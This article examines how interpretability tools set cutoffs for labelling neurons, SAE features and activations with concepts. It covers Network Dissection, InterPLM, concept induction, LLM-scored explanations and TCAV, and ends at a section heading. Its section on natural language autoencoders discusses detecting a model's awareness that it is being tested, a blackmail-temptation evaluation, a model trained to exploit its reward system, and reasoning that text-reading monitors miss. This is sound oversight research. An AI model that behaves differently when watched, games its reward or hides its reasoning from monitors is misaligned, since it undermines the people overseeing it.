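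Rarity also affects the activation threshold chosen by maximizing one of these scores. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (Holzmann, 2024) shows that as a class becomes rarer, the classifier with the best F1, IoU, MCC or kappa catches a very small share of the class's examples. Under the bell-curve model with a d-prime of 3, the threshold that maximizes F1 catches 94% of examples at a prevalence of 50%, 59% at 1% and 36% at 0.1%. Holzmann proposes modified versions of F1, MCC and kappa with an adjustable limit on how strict the threshold can become.

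### A ranking is not a cutoff

Both sanity tests compare scores for the same component, so they don't establish how high a score must be to count as a match. Even a component that matches nothing on the list has a highest-scoring concept. A fixed cutoff on F1 is also stricter for rare concepts. For example, the component above would pass a cutoff of 0.5 on the balanced set but fail it on the other set.

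## Cutoffs used by tools that rely on labelled data

Researchers who label thousands of components at once need a fixed cutoff, even if it is imperfect. Three families of tools that use labelled data apply very different cutoffs. Network Dissection, which labels units in image networks, requires an IoU above 0.04. InterPLM, which labels SAE features in protein models, requires an F1 above 0.5. Users of concept induction, another method for image networks, began with a significance test and later added a minimum effect size.

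### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. The method treats each unit as if its job were to mark those pixels:

1. Find the activity level that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images. This is its activation threshold.
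2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark the area above the threshold.
3. Compute the IoU between the marked pixels and the pixels of each concept, summed over the dataset.
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues then count the different concepts that have at least one detector in a layer, and call this count the number of unique detectors.

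They defend the cutoff by saying that a different one would change the number of detectors in every network but not the ranking of the networks. This is a good defence for comparing networks and layers, which was their purpose, but it doesn't support the label on any particular unit. If a stricter cutoff removed half of the detectors from every network, half of the labels would be lost even though the ranking stayed the same.

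To see what 0.04 demands of a unit, let *f* be the share of pixels on which the unit fires and *c* the share that the concept covers. The IoU is overlap / (f + c − overlap). Setting this to 1/25 gives an overlap of (f + c)/26, and therefore

precision = (1 + c/f) / 26 and hit rate = (1 + f/c) / 26

With *f* fixed at 0.5%, the same cutoff sets very different standards for different concepts:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Precision needed | Hit rate needed |
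|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 8% |
| 2% | 19% | 5% |
| 9.1% | 74% | 4% |
| 12.5% | 100% | 4% |

When the concept and a unit's firing each cover 0.5% of pixels, the unit can pass the cutoff with an F1 of 0.077, which means 12 of every 13 pixels it marks are wrong. That overlap is about 15 times what random marking would produce, so passing is reasonable evidence that the unit's firing correlates with the concept, but very weak evidence that the unit detects it.

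A concept that covers more than 12.5% of pixels can never pass, even if every pixel the unit marks is correct, because the unit marks too few of them. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of pixels can't pass either. The 9.1% row shows the average coverage of a colour, since Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names. At that coverage, a colour detector needs a precision of about 74%, while a detector of a small object can pass with 5%.

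These limits need adjusting because Bau and colleagues compute each IoU only on images that have a label from the concept's category. For stripes, that means images with any texture label. A unit that responds to stripes probably fires on more than 0.5% of the pixels in those images, which raises the upper limit. In general, a concept can pass only if it covers between 1/25 and 25 times as many pixels as the unit marks in the relevant images. Every image has colour labels, so the 12.5% limit still applies to colours.

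### The human check and the rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues also had raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk check the labels. Raters saw 15 images that strongly activated a unit, with the active patches highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of the patches. For the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, they accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The raters saw both kinds of label mixed together and did not know which was which, according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017).

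This is a fair test of whether the labels describe the top images, but not of the cutoff. The published results don't separate units above 0.04 from units below it. They also cover only units for which people had already agreed on a valid description (194 of the 256 in the last layer). Because the raters saw only images that activated the unit, they could not notice misses.

The rotation experiment is more informative about the cutoff, although Bau and colleagues ran it to test whether single units are special or whether any direction in a layer would match concepts equally well. They replaced the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information in the layer. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. They concluded that the match with human concepts depends on the particular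 units and does not follow from the network's ability to classify.

Random mixtures still passed the cutoff for 20% as many concepts as the real units did, so a direction can reach 0.04 without training having singled it out. This 20% is not a false discovery rate, because it counts concepts rather than units and because some mixtures may really respond to a concept.

### Whether 0.04 is too low

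Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls the cutoff "surprisingly low" and objects that Bau and colleagues never explain it. He adds that the best units they show reach an IoU of only 0.30, and that 37 units in one ResNet count as airplane detectors.

The complaint about the missing explanation is right, because the argument from rankings would support 0.02 or 0.10 equally well. The 0.30 is less damning than it looks. If airplanes covered 2% of pixels, a unit that marked 0.5% of pixels and was never wrong would score only 0.25, so part of the shortfall comes from the activation threshold rather than the unit. A researcher who keeps the 0.5% rule should at least report the highest possible score for each concept beside the actual one. The 37 airplane units may all respond to airplanes, but then none of them is the only airplane detector.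 Freiesleben's further objection, that removing such units usually does little harm, concerns whether the network uses them.

In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) still use Network Dissection to name the directions that their method finds in vision networks. They describe the tool as a best-effort approach, given the limits of the annotations. Their method learns a separate activation threshold for each direction, which removes the ceiling on IoU. In a test on synthetic data with three concepts, each covering a third of the image patches, every detector matched its concept with an IoU of 1. If those detectors had fired on only the top 0.5% of patches, none could have scored above 0.015, so all three would have failed the 0.04 cutoff.

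### InterPLM and other protein work

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each one as a token. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on the six layers of a small model, ESM-2-8M, and compared the features with annotations from Swiss-Prot, a database that experts curate by hand. The annotations cover 433 concepts, such as binding sites and zinc fingers.

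Simon and Zou divided 50,000 proteins into a validation half and a test half. They count a feature and a concept as a match if the pair's F1 is above 0.5 on both halves. Checking on fresh proteins is a strength because it removes many pairs that passed the first time by luck. They give no reason for choosing 0.5 in their methods section.

An F1 above 0.5 requires both precision and recall to exceed one third. A feature that fires on every instance of its concept can therefore pass even if nearly two thirds of its firings are wrong. Simon and Zou describe three features that match the beta barrels of one family of bacterial transport proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to that family, while the other two respond to beta barrels in general. If the third fires on every barrel in the family, its precision is about 44%. The cutoff gives all three features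 the same label, even though that label is too narrow for the last two.

### Counting recall by domain

InterPLM uses a modified F1. Many Swiss-Prot concepts are domains, stretches of a protein that can be hundreds of amino acids long, and a feature often fires on only a few positions within them. Simon and Zou therefore calculate recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the feature fires anywhere in it. For example, one feature fires on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain. On the 45 such proteins in the test set, its precision is 1, but its recall by position is 0.011, which gives an F1 of 0.02. Calculating recall by domain raises both its recall and its F1 to 1.

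Counting recall by domain is sensible if the claim is that the feature finds these domains, but wrong if the claim is that it marks where they begin and end. It also makes high recall easy to achieve for long domains, because one hit anywhere in a domain is enough. A feature that fired at random on 1% of amino acids would hit about 95% of domains that are 300 amino acids long. Such a feature would normally still fail, because its precision would only equal the concept's share of all amino acids. For long domains, then, the test depends almost entirely on precision. The usual conversion between F1 and IoU also no longer holds, because precision counts amino acids while recall counts domains.

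Some apparent false alarms also come from gaps in the database. For example, one feature fires on a position in a short pattern called the Nudix box. Simon and Zou found a protein that strongly activated this feature but had no Nudix box annotation, and another database confirmed that the protein contains a Nudix motif. Gaps like this lower measured precision, so the rule may reject some good features.

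### Choosing the best of five thresholds

For each pair of feature and concept, Simon and Zou tried activation thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 of the feature's maximum, and kept the one with the highest F1. This raises F1 partly because a suitable threshold makes a better detector, and partly by luck. Simon and Zou don't say whether they chose the threshold on the validation half and kept it for the test half. If they did, that luck doesn't inflate the test scores.

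Suppose that they chose again on the test half. The highest of five independent estimates of the same quantity exceeds the true value by 1.16 standard errors on average. For a feature with precision and recall near 0.5, counting only the sampling error in recall, the inflation is at most about:

| Domains in the test set | Inflation of F1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |

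The real figures should be smaller, because all five scores come from the same proteins and the five thresholds are rarely equally good. So choosing the threshold this way could change the result in borderline cases for rare concepts, but it can't explain most of the matches.

A feature's label depends on the threshold used to assign it. For example, a feature might match zinc fingers only when its activity exceeds 80% of its maximum. Someone who applies the label whenever the feature is active will see many more false alarms than the published score implies.

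### Features, neurons and shuffled weights

InterPLM reports that up to 2,548 features in a layer clearly match a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. Most of that gap arises because the SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons (10,240 against 320). The 46 neurons are 14% of their layer. The 2,548 would be 25% of the features, but Simon and Zou also report that Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of features. As their methods section suggests, the 2,548 probably counts feature-concept pairs, so a feature that matches two concepts is counted twice.

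The fixed thresholds probably favour the features too. Simon and Zou rescaled each neuron so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. A typical neuron takes both positive and negative values, so after rescaling it is likely to exceed 0.15 on most amino acids, which leaves only three useful thresholds. A neuron whose activity drops when the concept is present has little chance of passing. The number of concepts with a match is better evidence for SAEs, at up to 143 for features and 15 for neurons, though having more candidates also raises that number.

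As a control, Simon and Zou also shuffled the values within each of the model's weight matrices, trained new SAEs on the result, and applied the same rule. No feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds matched individual amino acids. An F1 above 0.5 for a biological concept is therefore hard to reach without a trained model. But features can easily reach that score without one when the concept is plain from the input, such as "this amino acid is glycine", so even an F1 of 0.99 for such a concept would be little evidence of what the model has learned.

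Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, reused the 0.5 cutoff and the recall per domain without adding a reason for either. Their SAEs for a 3-billion-parameter model matched 233 of 476 concepts, while those for an 8-million-parameter model matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of SAE. As with Network Dissection, a shared cutoff is enough to support this comparison, but it doesn't establish that the larger model represents 49% of the concepts, since a different cutoff would give a different percentage.

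The larger model's SAEs matched about 76% of domains but only 14 to 16% of motifs, which are short patterns. The model may represent motifs less clearly, but the scoring rule also makes long annotations easier to find. We can't tell these two explanations apart from the published percentages.

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, object to labelling features after training, because one feature often mixes several concepts. They assign concepts to features in advance and use the annotations during training to make each feature respond to its own concept. F1 then measures how well an assigned feature detects its concept, with no search for the best match. However, such a feature is close to a trained probe, so a high score shows that a researcher can extract the concept from the model's activations using labels, not that an SAE would find it without them.

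### Concept induction

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that draws its labels from about 2 million classes in a hierarchy based on Wikipedia. A reasoning program searches for a description that fits the images that activate a neuron but not the images that don't. The description can combine classes, as in "bed and pillow".

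*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) applied the method to 64 neurons in a network that classifies scenes. For each neuron, images that produce at least 80% of its highest activity go in one group, and images that produce at most 20% go in another. The program scores a description by its coverage, the share of images in the two groups that the description sorts correctly.

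Coverage is a form of accuracy, so a useless label can score highly when one group of images is much larger than the other. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026) repeated the first study's procedure on a retrained network, and its counts imply that only about ten of 793 images per neuron reached the 80% mark. If 400 images were in the low group, a label that fitted no images would have a coverage of 0.98. The labels that the first study later confirmed had coverages between 0.89 and 0.998, so coverage can't be used to distinguish a good label from one that fits no images.

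To test each label on new photographs, the researchers searched Google Images for it and collected up to 100 pictures. They confirmed the label if at least 80% of the pictures in a first batch made the neuron fire. The published medians suggest that any activity above zero counted as firing. On the remaining fifth of the pictures, they ran a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all images by activity and checks whether those for the neuron's own label rank higher than those for other labels. Of the 64 neurons in the first study, 32 met the 80% rule, and 29 of these also had a p-value below 0.05.

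Four neurons from the two studies, which appeared in March and August, show what the significance test accepts:

| Neuron | Fires on images for its label | Fires on other images | p | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Crosswalk" (March) | 95% | 23% | < 0.00001 | Yes |
| "Car" (August) | 100% | 66% | 0.006 | Yes |
| "Skyscraper" (August) | 80% | 70% | 0.16 | No |
| "Cars" (March) | 95% | 73% | 0.27 | No |

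The test was useful in March, when it rejected a "cars" neuron that the 80% rule had accepted. But the "car" neuron that passed in August behaves much more like the rejected neuron than like the crosswalk neuron. If 1% of images showed cars, only about 1.5% of the August neuron's firings would be on images of cars.

Some of the "other" images may also show cars. The percentages are consistent with 1,260 other images, 20 for each of the other 63 neurons, and two of those neurons have the label "cars". Leaving out their 40 images would lower the 66% to no less than 65%. Pictures of bridges and skyscrapers may also contain cars, but pictures of bathtubs and toilets rarely do.

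### Why significance is not enough

The 80% rule limits misses and ignores false alarms. The Mann–Whitney test might seem to make up for that, but it answers only whether the two groups differ at all. The size of the difference is Cliff's delta, the probability that a random image with the concept produces more activity than one without it, minus the probability of the reverse. It equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it is 0 for an unrelated neuron and 1 for perfect separation. With *m* images in one group and *n* in the other, the test statistic is roughly

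z = delta × √( 3mn / (m + n + 1) )

For the August "car" neuron, the absolute value of z was 2.68. With 20 car images and 1,260 others, this implies a delta of about 0.35, or an AUROC of 0.67. With a hundred times as many images in each group, a delta of 0.026 would have been significant at the 0.05 level, though its AUROC of 0.513 is barely better than guessing. A researcher can therefore get almost any neuron with a slight preference to pass the test by collecting more images.

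Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, dealt with this in November by requiring a delta of at least 0.33 in absolute value and a p-value below 0.05. They studied networks that classify images of crops, weeds and flowers, and asked whether neurons respond to properties such as edges and texture in small patches of the images. They generated descriptions from 70% of the images and tested them on the rest. Of 48,013 neuron–description pairs, 22,332 were significant, and 13,164 of those also met the delta cutoff.

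The effect of the second condition varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Significant pairs | Also delta ≥ 0.33 | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava | 21,397 | 6,046 | 2,164 | 64% |
| OpenSprayer | about 10,000 | 3,888 | 2,195 | 44% |
| Oxford-102 | about 8,200 | 5,274 | 3,107 | 41% |
| Sugarcane | about 3,000 | 5,482 | 4,057 | 26% |
| WeedCrop | 2,822 | 1,642 | 1,641 | 0.1% |

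The rule removed a larger share of the significant pairs in larger datasets, as one would expect if many of them were significant only because there were so many images. Size does not fully explain the pattern, since Sugarcane is hardly larger than WeedCrop. Cassava would have had the most matches of the five datasets if significance were the only condition, but with both conditions it has fewer than any except WeedCrop, and the lowest rate of matches among the pairs tested.

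A minimum effect size is a clear improvement, because collecting more images no longer makes a weak neuron pass. The value 0.33 is less clearly justified, since Dalal and colleagues chose it because it starts the "medium" band on a general scale from negligible to large. It corresponds to an AUROC of 0.665, or a d-prime of 0.6 under the bell-curve model. At the midpoint threshold, such a neuron would fire on 62% of images with the concept and 38% of those without. The "car" neuron, with a delta of about 0.35, would pass this rule too.

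### The rules side by side

| Tool | Activation threshold | Declaration cutoff | Reason given | Lets in | Keeps out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Top 0.5% of positions | IoU > 0.04 | Rankings of networks stay the same | Units with 8% precision and hit rate, if the concept covers 0.5% of pixels | Any concept covering over 12.5% of pixels, if the unit fires on 0.5% |
| InterPLM | Best of five for each pair | F1 > 0.5 on both halves, recall by domain | None | Features with nearly two thirds of firings wrong | Features that find a third of domains or fewer |
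| Concept induction, March and August 2026 | Apparently zero | Fires on 80% of target images, and p < 0.05 | Usual significance level | A "car" neuron that fires on 66% of other images | Precise neurons that miss over a fifth of target images |
| Concept induction, November 2026 | None needed | p < 0.05 and delta ≥ 0.33 | Start of the "medium" band | Neurons with an AUROC of 0.67 | Small differences that are significant only in large samples |

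## Cutoffs on explanations scored by a language model

Broden covers about 1,200 concepts and Swiss-Prot about 430. An SAE for a language model can have more than 100,000 features, and nobody knows in advance which concepts to collect labels for. Another language model therefore labels most of these features by reading texts that activate each one and writing a short explanation of what the texts have in common. Researchers then test a language model on the explanation and apply their cutoff to its score.

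### Explaining a feature and scoring the explanation

EleutherAI, an AI research group, released open-source software for both steps in July 2024. The software marks the tokens on which a feature fires and gives the marked texts to a language model, which writes an explanation. Explanations based only on the texts that activated a feature most were too narrow to cover weaker activations. Using texts from the whole range of activations gave better explanations. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation is poor, even if the feature has a clear meaning.

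Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the approach in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Their test is called simulation. A language model gets the explanation and a text, and predicts the neuron's activity on every token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity:

score = covariance(predicted, real) / (standard deviation of predicted × standard deviation of real)

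Feldhus and Kopf note that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. At a score of 0.8, the predictions account for 64% of the variance in a neuron's real activity on the tested tokens.

EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $96,000 by simulation, but $2,540 by either of two simpler tests, detection and fuzzing.

In **detection**, the scoring model reads whole texts and says which ones should activate the feature, given the explanation. EleutherAI uses 50 texts on which the feature fires, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random texts on which it is silent. The score is balanced accuracy:

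score = ½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of silent texts rejected)

In **fuzzing**, the scorer sees a text with some tokens marked and says whether those tokens fit the label. This is useful for labels such as "conjunctions and transitional phrases that signify contrast or condition", the label of one feature on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. Most long texts contain such a phrase, so detection could hardly separate the texts that activate the feature from the rest.

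"Fuzzing" refers to two different tests. EleutherAI's original version uses 70 texts that all activate the feature, and marks the wrong tokens in 20 of them. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* uses 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 that do not, with random tokens marked in the latter. Both use balanced accuracy, but the original does not test whether the feature stays inactive on any text. EleutherAI also found that its scorer was very poor at identifying the wrongly marked tokens, even though the software had picked them at random.

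Anthropic's specificity rubric, which Templeton and colleagues introduced in 2024, covers only texts on which the feature fires. A language model reads the text, the feature's activity and the label, and rates how well the label fits, from 0 if it is irrelevant to 3 if it cleanly identifies the activating part of the text. The feature's score is the average rating. The AlexNet butterfly unit would score almost perfectly on such a rubric for its 60 most active images, although a threshold that selects only those images misses 95% of Monarchs.

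### What a balanced accuracy of 0.90 means

Suppose that a feature fires on 1% of texts. In a detection test, the scorer accepts 90% of the texts on which it fires and rejects 90% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. At those rates, 10,000 ordinary texts would give:

| | Label fits, says the scorer | Label does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Feature silent | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
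| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

If the scorer's answers are used as the concept labels, the feature's precision is 90%, but its hit rate is only 90 / 1,080, or 8%. The feature is inactive on the other 990 texts that the scorer judged to fit its label. The scorer may be wrong about some of these, in which case the true hit rate is higher.

The low figure is a hit rate because detection selects texts by whether the feature fires, then checks whether the label fits them. In a test that starts from texts labelled for the concept, the low figure is the precision instead. If a feature fires on 90% of texts with a concept and 10% of texts without it, balanced accuracy is again 0.90. For a concept present in 1% of texts, the hit rate is then 90% and the precision is 8%.

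The same detection score can also describe very different features. These all fire on 1% of texts:

| Balanced accuracy | Activating texts accepted | Silent texts rejected | Precision | Hit rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 8% | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 5% | 0.09 |
| 0.70 | 40% | 100% | 40% | 100% | 0.57 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 2% | 0.04 |

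The feature in the fourth row has a much higher F1 than those in the second and third, but a cutoff of 0.8 on balanced accuracy would reject it and accept the other two. Publishing the two shares separately, along with how often the feature fires, would let readers tell these cases apart.

Even a perfect score leaves the hit rate uncertain, because the test uses so few silent texts. A scorer that rejects all 20 might still accept up to 14% of silent texts in general (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that limit, the hit rate would be 7% for a feature that fires on 1% of texts. With 100 silent texts, the limit falls to 3%, but the hit rate could still be as low as 25%.

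### Why labels that are too broad score well

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that in 10,000 texts it fires on five with "don't stop" and five with "won't stop", and that another 50 texts contain "stop" in other settings. With a scorer that applies every label correctly, the expected detection scores are:

| Label | Precision | Hit rate | Detection score |
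|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" | 50% | 100% | 0.75 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| "stop" | 100% | 17% | 0.998 |

The narrow label loses a quarter of a point because it doesn't fit half of the activating texts, which make up most of the test. The broad label loses almost nothing because 20 random silent texts have only a 10% chance of including one of the 50 that would show that it is too broad. Simulation has the same weakness, since a simulator that predicts activity on every "stop" can still get a high correlation if the tested texts contain few counterexamples.

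EleutherAI calls this a bias towards recall because it treats the explanation as the detector, but it is a bias towards precision if the feature is the detector. The bias gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific, because random texts are even less likely to contain a near miss.

One remedy is to choose texts on which the feature does not fire from those that activate similar features. EleutherAI tried this with features whose directions in the network were close to that of the feature under test. It put the results in an appendix because the method did not properly account for features that fire together.

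### Writing new texts from the label

EleutherAI's generation test measures the hit rate more directly by starting from the explanation. A language model reads the explanation and writes ten texts that should activate the feature, and the score is the share that do. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations tested on a GPT-2 SAE, none of the texts activated the feature. EleutherAI suggests that the model may have written poor examples, or that the explanation may have left out context necessary for the feature to activate.

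Tian and colleagues' sensitivity study helps to separate these, because its new texts imitated real activating texts instead of following a label. It still found 82 features that fired on half of the new texts or fewer. Ten texts per feature give only a rough estimate of the hit rate. A feature with a true hit rate of 70% would fire on five or fewer about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may have higher true hit rates than the study measured. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 features that fired on two or fewer.

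New texts can also inflate a feature's score, because a language model tends to write typical examples. Asked for texts with "stop", it might mostly write "don't stop" and rarely mention a bus stop. A generation test also can't measure precision, because it doesn't show what else makes the feature fire, so it can complement detection but not replace it.

Huang and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of error in OpenAI's neuron explanations. For explanations that had scored very well by simulation, the neurons had a hit rate of 64% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of about 0.56. An explanation could therefore score well even if its neuron missed about a third of the examples of the supposed concept and fired on other things half the time it fired.

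### The cutoffs in use

Published cutoffs on these scores mostly serve to select features for further work. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, a 2026 conference paper, uses about 300 interpretable features to train a small model for comparing texts. It selects features that score above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, but gives no reason for choosing 0.7. A few bad features do little harm for that purpose. But 0.7 would be a very weak standard for declaring that a feature represents a concept, as the table of balanced accuracies shows. Neuronpedia's description of its fuzzing score sets no pass mark, so readers have to decide what counts as high.

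The same paper does justify a cutoff for a different test, intruder detection, which doesn't require an explanation of the feature. The judge sees four texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, so the paper calls features that score 20% or lower probably uninterpretable, and sorts the rest into four bands up to "very high" at 80 to 100%. The reasoning is sound, but the cutoff is lenient, because on a test with ten questions, a judge who guessed every answer would score above 20% about a third of the time. Passing also shows only that the activating texts have something recognisable in common, not that any particular label is right.

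The effect of a cutoff also depends on the scorer, so a score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing who or what gave it. People averaged 64% on intruder detection, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, averaged 27%, so a cutoff of 50% would give very different results for the two. EleutherAI likewise found that detection and fuzzing scores for the same explanations changed with the size of the scoring model.

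*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used automatic descriptions to help find candidate neurons, then tested those neurons separately. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their effects on the model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The descriptions were good enough to find useful neurons, but a separate test was needed to measure how well those neurons worked.

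### Translating activations directly into text

Newer tools skip the feature and its label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Since nobody knows what an activation really encodes, there is no direct way to check the text, as Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains. Training therefore rewards text from which the second model can rebuild the activation accurately. The measure is the fraction of variance explained:

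FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt vectors / mean squared distance of the real vectors from their average)

Always guessing the average vector would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished tools score 0.6 to 0.8. The score measures how much of the activation can be reconstructed from the text, not how many statements in the text are true. Deleting a true statement usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify the false statements in a single explanation.

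Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report several other checks. In five tests with known answers, the explanations became more informative with training, though one score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. The explanations broadly agreed with SAE features, but often made more specific claims than the features could confirm. In another experiment, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation, made matching edits throughout, and converted the edit into a change in the model's activations. This changed the model's planned rhyme about half the time.

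The tools also made false statements about the input text at a substantial rate that did not fall with training. One explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentions. Statements were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred over several tokens. Anyone can catch these errors by reading the input, but that doesn't work for statements about what the model believes.

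That makes it hard to validate one of the tools' main uses, finding out whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if the explanation of at least one token referred to a test. Under this rule, a grader that wrongly flagged 1% of explanations would flag about 40% of transcripts if its errors were independent. In practice, it flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as the approximate noise level. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

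Measuring the noise on real use is a better basis for a cutoff than most in the field, but 50 transcripts are too few to set it at 4%, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. Changing how test-like the situation seemed gives stronger evidence. Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the measured rate of awareness on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the rates are useful for comparing conditions but are not calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

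The tools can miss things too. On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the tool found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, probably because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage. In a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system, a tool applied to a layer just before the middle detected the model's knowledge of those flaws. Tools applied two thirds of the way through produced explanations that mentioned particular biases but not the reward system behind them. An auditor who sees no mention of a concept therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

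Anthropic nevertheless sees a growing need to monitor models by reading their activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read only a model's text may therefore catch fewer problems, so Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations.

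## Comparing against chance and against untrained models

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what an unrelated component would get. If a component fires at random on a share f of inputs, and the concept has prevalence π, its precision is about π and its hit rate about f, so its F1 is about 2πf / (π + f). When f and π are both 1%, its F1 is about 0.01. When both are 50%, it is about 0.5, and a component that fired on every input would get 0.67. A cutoff of 0.5 is therefore far above chance for a rare concept and at or below chance for a common one.

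Random firing is also an easy rival to beat. A feature that fires on the word "Paris" beats it by a huge margin, but so might a feature from a network that nobody has trained, because the word enters both networks as a distinctive vector. The right null depends on the claim:

| Null | How to build it | What beating it is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels among the inputs at random | The activity is associated with the concept |
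| Random directions | Score random mixtures of the layer's neurons | This component matches the concept better than an arbitrary direction does |
| Untrained network | Repeat the whole analysis on a copy with random weights | Training produced the match |
| Random dictionary | Train an SAE but keep its directions or firing patterns random | The SAE found the feature by learning |

The rotation experiment in Network Dissection used random directions, and InterPLM's shuffled weights are a version of the untrained network.

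*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula that works for any of these. The researcher builds B examples of the null, scores each in the same way as the real component, and computes

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 keeps p from ever being zero. With 20 null examples the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

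### TCAV's significance test

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, shows how much can go wrong with a poorly chosen null. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed it to measure whether a concept such as stripes affects an image classifier's prediction of a class such as zebra:

1. Collect images with the concept and a batch of random images, and record one layer's activations on both.
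2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept images, is the concept activation vector (CAV), *v*.
3. For each zebra image *x*, compute the sensitivity S(x) = ∇h(x) · *v*, where ∇h(x) is the gradient of the classifier's zebra score with respect to the layer's activations. S(x) is positive if a small step along *v* would raise the zebra score.
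4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity.

Kim and colleagues pointed out that even a random set of images produces a CAV, so they repeated the procedure with different batches of random images, typically 500 times, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. They also halved the significance level to correct for testing two hypotheses.

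This test is easy to pass. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, the standard error over 500 runs is 0.0045, and any average more than 0.01 away from 0.5 is significant. The runs also share the same concept images. Even if those images were chosen at random, *v* would tend to point in a similar direction each time, so its score could stay on the same side of 0.5. Repeating the runs therefore shows that the score is stable, but not that an arbitrary set of images would score differently.

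### Replacing the t-test with shuffled labels

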